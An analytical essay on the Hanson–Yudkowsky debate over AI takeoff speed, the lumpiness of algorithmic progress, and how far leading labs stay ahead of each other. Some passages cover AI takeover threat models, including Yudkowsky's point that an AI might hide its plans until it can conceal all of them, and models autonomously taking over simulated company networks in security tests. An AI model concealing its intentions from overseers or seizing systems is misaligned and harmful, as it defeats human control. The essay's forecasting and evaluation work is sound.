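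Thresholds are a serious problem for inferring smooth effects from smooth inputs, but less of a problem for Hanson's claim that one project is unlikely to dominate the rest. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. The Soviet Union then tested its own bomb, helped by designs its spies had stolen. An AI with a four-year lead might gain far more from it than the United States did, particularly if it spent the time improving itself. But the project that first crosses a threshold still has to turn its advantage into a decisive lead before the others cross it too.

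### What six months is worth

The value of a head start depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose two projects follow the same smooth curve, with one six months behind the other. If capability multiplies by *g* each year, the leader is √*g* times as capable as the follower:

| Growth in capability | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 1.4 times |
| Tenfold every year | 3.2 times |
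| Tenfold every month | 1,000,000 times |

Hanson's own growth forecast suggests that small steps might not stop one project from pulling far ahead. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 paper in which Hanson predicted that, with machine intelligence, the world economy would double every month to every year. If AI projects improved at those rates, a project six months ahead would be 1.4 to 64 times as capable as each rival. At the upper end, it would be more capable than sixty rivals combined, even if it had never made a large jump.

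A Hansonian can reply that rivals would lag by less than six months. If they copy most advances within a month, a leader whose capability doubles every month is only twice as capable as they are. Hanson's conclusion can therefore survive fast growth, but only if ideas spread faster as progress speeds up. Engineers who change jobs and scientists who read one another's papers may spread ideas quickly enough in an industry that doubles every year, but far too slowly in one that grows tenfold in a month.

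### What later arguments for continuity kept

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, became the best-known defender of continuity, the view that AI capability will pass through intermediate levels without large sudden jumps. Alexander says that Christiano took over the "gradualist torch" from Hanson, and that his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" revisits some of Hanson's old arguments and adds new ones.

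Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth rather than the size of ideas. He expected world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output had been doubling about every 25 years, so he was still predicting an extraordinary boom, but one with an intermediate stage. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would come first and would itself be very powerful, and that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it.

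His answer to the chimpanzee comparison also differs from Hanson's. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI companies are trying to build useful systems, so they will make any easy change that would make a product ten times better. Alexander compares the chimpanzee case to a company that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally sets one up, but a company that cares about profit would have done so years earlier.

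In their 2021 dialogues, Christiano gave Yudkowsky two general reasons for expecting continuity: making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and bigger rewards usually attract more people to the work. The first closely resembles Hanson's earlier point that a useful tool needs many small insights. The second adds competition to the argument, since an easy-to-find insight of enormous value is unlikely to remain undiscovered in a crowded field, whatever the general distribution of idea sizes.

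Yudkowsky accepted that precursors would exist. Fermi's reactor, he said, had been almost self-sustaining an hour before it became self-sustaining. But he denied that an AI with 19 of 20 necessary insights must have 95% of its successor's ability, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have had far less than a tenth of the human impact. Other people's reactions could also cause jumps, since an AI has reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of its plans and to act once it can hide all of them.

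He also rejected economic output as a measure, because regulators might keep self-driving cars off the road until after a much more powerful AI arrived. He mainly expected growth to stay ordinary until AI suddenly killed everyone. This makes his view hard to test in advance, since ordinary growth would fit both his view and the view that no such AI is near equally well. Christiano's test is clearer, though it could fail simply because companies adopt new technology slowly.

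Both men agreed that competition between firms and the usual course of technology were relevant, but they disagreed about whether general intelligence was a special case. Christiano never claimed certainty, and in 2022 he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In November 2026, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, his forecasts had been 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. His main short-term worry was that AI is doing more and more of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing very little chance of a smooth-looking transition, but remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described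 much the same world in 2016.

The new forecast is consistent with continuity, which sets no minimum length for the intermediate stages. But it casts doubt on whether his 2018 test would be met. If superintelligence arrived within a year and output soon began to double annually, there would be no time for a complete four-year doubling first.

Christiano also agrees with Hanson that advances leak, but he considers this dangerous. He thinks frontier laboratories are too poorly protected to stop thieves from taking powerful systems or the methods for building them. A laboratory that saw its models going wrong might then be unable to slow down, because someone else would have the same technology. He wants the laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure what they have.

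### Byrnes and the return of the small team

Steven Byrnes revived something close to Yudkowsky's scenario in "Foom and Doom" (2025). He expects someone to discover a fairly simple kind of algorithm, different from today's large language models, that could take a small group from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one with little further research. He does not expect today's models to grow into superintelligence, but he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think those models are on a smooth path to it.

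In a reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version at about 3%. In that version, a team with less computing power than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. He thought the huge investment in AI since 2008 was evidence for the continuous view, but only by about two to one, so someone who began very confident of Byrnes's picture should remain fairly confident.

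Greenblatt gave about a 20% chance that, at some point before superintelligence, a new approach or a large advance in algorithms would bring a lump of at least two years' worth of progress at once. He expected such advances to appear first where computing power was plentiful, and poor versions of a technology to come before good ones. The last point resembles Christiano's argument and, more distantly, Hanson's, though Greenblatt credited neither of them for it.

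Thomas Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, complains that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are very unclear concepts. Much of the confusion disappears once continuity, speed and locality have separate columns:

| | Continuity | Speed | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Mostly continuous, through many small gains | Growth could accelerate greatly within a few years | Global |
| Yudkowsky | A jump in impact, even if some underlying measure is smooth | Weeks or hours | One project |
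| Christiano | Probably continuous | Years in his 2018 essay; possibly under a year by 2026 | Several projects, with leaks and theft |
| Byrnes | A jump, from a new kind of algorithm | Fast once someone finds it | Possibly one small team |
| Greenblatt | Mostly continuous, with some chance of a large jump | About six months to a few years | Groups with a lot of computing power |

Christiano is close to Hanson on continuity and locality, yet he puts the risk of an AI takeover within the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. These views are compatible because people could lose control of AIs built by many projects even if no project gained a decisive lead.

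## How lumpy has AI progress been since 2008?

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo trained first on expert human games and used one neural network to choose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, trained on no human games, and beat every earlier version.

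Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. Hanson had expected the need for accumulated knowledge to hinder rapid gains, but the program played better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Hanson had also expected capable systems to need parts from many specialised suppliers, but one laboratory built this one with a few existing ideas. Yudkowsky was also struck that Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond human reach within about two years, without any program rewriting itself.

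Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task. Programmers have long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as another. He agreed that architecture can matter a lot within a single tool, but argued that a system able to do most of the world's work would have to combine many tools and get many details right. In *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier reply about Go, he had granted that a small, secretive team can sometimes find an innovation that transforms a product. He claimed only that such big lumps are rare, and it would have taken something like two in a row to change his mind.

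In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson quoted the challenge in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* and answered it with his citation test. He had given a better answer in 2017, when he said the best evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest AI systems turned out to be. Systems of that kind, which barely existed in 2017, are now available to examine.

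### One model for many tasks

In February 2019 Hanson wrote *How Lumpy AI Services?* about a book-length report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translating, planning or testing other systems, often supplied by separate firms. Each service's job would be too narrow to give it a reason to take over the world. Learning to do a job and doing it would be separate services.

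Hanson noticed that Drexler was also arguing against lumpiness, but of a different kind. Hanson's argument was about the size of innovations, while Drexler's was about task lumpiness, the degree to which one system must handle many tasks together because splitting them up would be inefficient. Either kind of lumpiness can be high while the other is low. For example, one model could do every office job and still have improved through thousands of small steps at ten competing firms, while a single large discovery might improve only translation.

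Drexler's critics expected tasks to be lumpy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quoted, thought recent AI showed that one system trained end to end beats a carefully divided one. He expected separate services to come first and a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Hanson answered with the economics of firms. A company makes a part itself when the part needs close coordination with the rest of the product, or when a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Since Marx, people have wrongly expected a few giant firms to take over the economy.

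Shah's forecast has held up better. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, criticizes Drexler for neglecting foundation models, the large models that companies train on broad data and then put to many uses. Its author had read the report and imagined a firm that trains a new model from scratch for each task. Instead, the same model now writes software, translates and drafts contracts. Drexler's separation of learning from doing has lasted better, since companies still mostly train a model first and then run it without changing what it has learned.

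The basic design of these models is fairly simple, which fits poorly with Hanson's claim that broad ability needs complicated systems. But the models are trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, which is content in his sense. He was right that a mind needs a great deal of content, though he overestimated how much structure engineers would have to build by hand.

General-purpose models make a lead more valuable, though they do not put any one company ahead, since several companies sell them. In Drexler's world, a firm with the best translation service would have to buy everything else from others, whereas a firm with the best general model is ahead in translation, programming and AI research at once.

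### Scoring the debate

Hanson returned to the question in May 2022 with *Foom Update*. He conceded that architecture substantially influenced the performance of recent systems, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. These systems had done almost no self-improvement, so they did not look to him like the early stages of a foom. He also noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best. This observation bears most directly on his conclusion, but he called it only weak evidence.

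A year later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched some 700 pages of the debate for predictions that later events had tested, and judged Hanson's record slightly better overall.

| Question | Whom the review favoured | What it means for Hanson's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, the hand-entered store of knowledge, promising? | Yudkowsky, clearly | Weakens his use of Lenat to show that content matters most |
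| Would AI come before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky, by a little | Hardly affects it |
| Can AI projects share what their systems have learned? | Hanson | Supports the premise that advances leak |
| Do better algorithms carry over from one project to another? | Hanson | Supports the same premise |
| Does AI need huge computing power, or mainly clever algorithms? | Hanson | Supports the claim that powerful insights are rare |
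| Does AI need content that humans have made? | Unclear | Supports him if language models matter more than Go programs |
| Does progress come from a few big insights or many small ones? | Hanson, on one reading | Supports his first premise |

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in machine learning doubled about every six months, and developers needed nearly every doubling. One reader defended him by arguing that researchers in 2008 might have invented today's methods if given modern chips, but would have got a long way on the computers they already had if given today's research papers instead.

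Readers also disputed the verdict on sharing. One sided with Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one. Another pointed out that engineers can merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, but usually only if both began from the same partly trained model. These are fair objections to the idea of AIs sharing what they have learned, but they matter less for the lumpiness argument, which depends only on rivals catching up. Hobbyists were already catching up in 2023 by training small models on text that GPT-4 had written.

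The last row of the table bears most on lumpiness, but the evidence for it was thin. The review relied partly on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A critic answered that the main difference was much more computing power, and that the first system to reach a new level often looks complicated only because nobody has simplified it yet. Yudkowsky has claimed that models like GPT-3 proved him right about simple designs, but the reviewer searched the debate for the prediction Yudkowsky remembered making and did not find it. Another commenter concluded that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may have been no better than astrology.

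Hanson did not change his mind. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he explained that the economy has grown steadily because innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". He also expected the next great economic transition within a few centuries, which now looks much too slow, but the lumpiness argument does not depend on his timing. He was still defending his views in July 2024, in a two-hour debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, excerpted in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*.

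### Where the gains came from

Researchers have since tried to measure how much of the progress in language models came from a few big ideas, by estimating how much less computing power newer methods need to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the requirement had fallen by a factor of roughly 20,000 in nine years, with the transformer accounting for a factor of about seven. Because such gains multiply, their shares should be compared using logarithms, and log 7 / log 20,000 is about 20%. On this estimate, the transformer, the most famous idea in the field, contributed as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress, which would support Hanson's view that AI progress is not very lumpy.

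Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a very different answer experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying the separate gains.

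That left most of the estimated progress unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the older LSTM networks at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, by logarithm |
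|---|---|---|
| From LSTM networks to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

This is the best evidence so far against Hanson's first premise as applied to AI. It rests on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research found for 2012 to 2023. If small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues missed made up that whole shortfall, the transformer's share would drop to about 59%, still a majority.

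Hanson's defenders have two better replies than disputing the extrapolation. The transformer combined older ideas, which fits Hanson's third reason for doubting big insights. The experiments also leave out the selection of training data and everything developers do after the first stage of training, both of which have involved a great deal of detailed work. Still, a 352-fold gain is hard to describe as one small step among many. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, the same year as AlphaGo Zero. If Hanson wanted two big lumps in a row, these may qualify, though nobody could have measured the transformer's gain until companies had spent far more on training.

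If new designs gain little on small computers, the research papers in the reader's thought experiment about 2008 would have helped much less than the reader supposed.

None of this gave Google a decisive lead, because it published the idea and OpenAI, Anthropic and many others built on it. The full benefit arrived gradually as training budgets grew, so even a very large insight produced no overnight jump. Hanson's conclusion held here because ideas leak, as he assumed, even though his premise about small steps failed.

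But a company that found the next transformer might keep it secret. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that ideas of this kind are worth most to whoever has the most computing power, and that small experiments may not reveal them. This weakens Hanson's premise that advantages open to every team cannot separate them, because only a few of the teams that could read the transformer paper could afford the 352-fold version.

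### How far ahead is the leader?

The leading companies are close together, so Hanson's 2022 remark about the best system and its nearest rivals still holds. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (19 November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Astra is three points behind on a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 ten days earlier, so its lead over OpenAI on the Epoch index lasted well under a month.

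Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. The best are Chinese and trail by some months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, calls the lead of closed American models large and warns that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences without that lead. A few months can be a large lead because the field moves so fast. Other rich laboratories quickly copy or rediscover advances, while everyone else gets them more slowly.

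Comparisons of public models can miss a lead that a company has not yet revealed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give an example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a look back at the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book of the same name. They report that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. In April, the company announced a project to head off a cybersecurity crisis.

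The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this ability on simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date", that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network without help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network. The task was easier because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access.

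An attack on a network has many steps, so a modest rise in reliability at each step can take AI from never succeeding to always succeeding within a few models, which looks like a very large lump. The result is evidence against the view that AI's effects will grow smoothly, but it is only weak evidence about the size of the ideas behind the models.

Mythos's lead did not last either. OpenAI had passed Anthropic's April result by 1 December at the latest, so the lead lasted under eight months. It was probably shorter, because Yudkowsky and colleagues say OpenAI's agents first broke into other companies in July. That date is only a rough marker, since a real break-in and a controlled test are different measures. For part of that time, one company may have had hacking abilities that no rival could match, yet it did not pull far ahead of the world. This gives Hanson some support, but it would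 be stronger support if Anthropic had tried and failed to dominate others with its lead, rather than warning people about it.

### AI's part in AI research

Hanson's 2022 observation that AI did almost no self-improvement is out of date. Even then, a reader of *Foom Update* suggested that "human-assisted FOOM" had begun, because better tools were making it easier for people to improve AI. Developers now agree that AI does much of their work, but they report different speedups.

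Google DeepMind has given two accounts of whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", it reported no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in its organisation. In an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

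The statements may not conflict. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, a much broader category than the process Yudkowsky described in 2008. AI could also be helping a great deal while the remaining problems get harder, keeping overall progress steady. Where the statements do conflict, the October account deserves more weight because it included measurements.

Anthropic has published a chart of how much of its research AI has automated. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of claims about imminent superintelligence, noted that the highest level on the chart was still at 0%. He argued that automating tasks is a long way from speeding up progress. He wrote that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but deliver products only moderately faster, with unclear benefits to users. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work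 between tasks. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is also sceptical; *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises its view as being that an explosion is not imminent.

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If people still do a tenth of the research at their old speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. If they do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. Progress can therefore look steady for years while AI takes over most of the work, then speed up sharply when AI takes over the last part. Narayanan himself singles out a fully closed loop, with no people in it, as something governments should consider regulating.

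So far the record supports Hanson on recursion, since AI's growing share of AI development work has not let any one developer pull far ahead of the others. Narayanan also worries that researchers who all use similar models will end up with similar ideas. That would be bad for science, but it would help keep rivals' capabilities similar unless one company kept a much better research model to itself.
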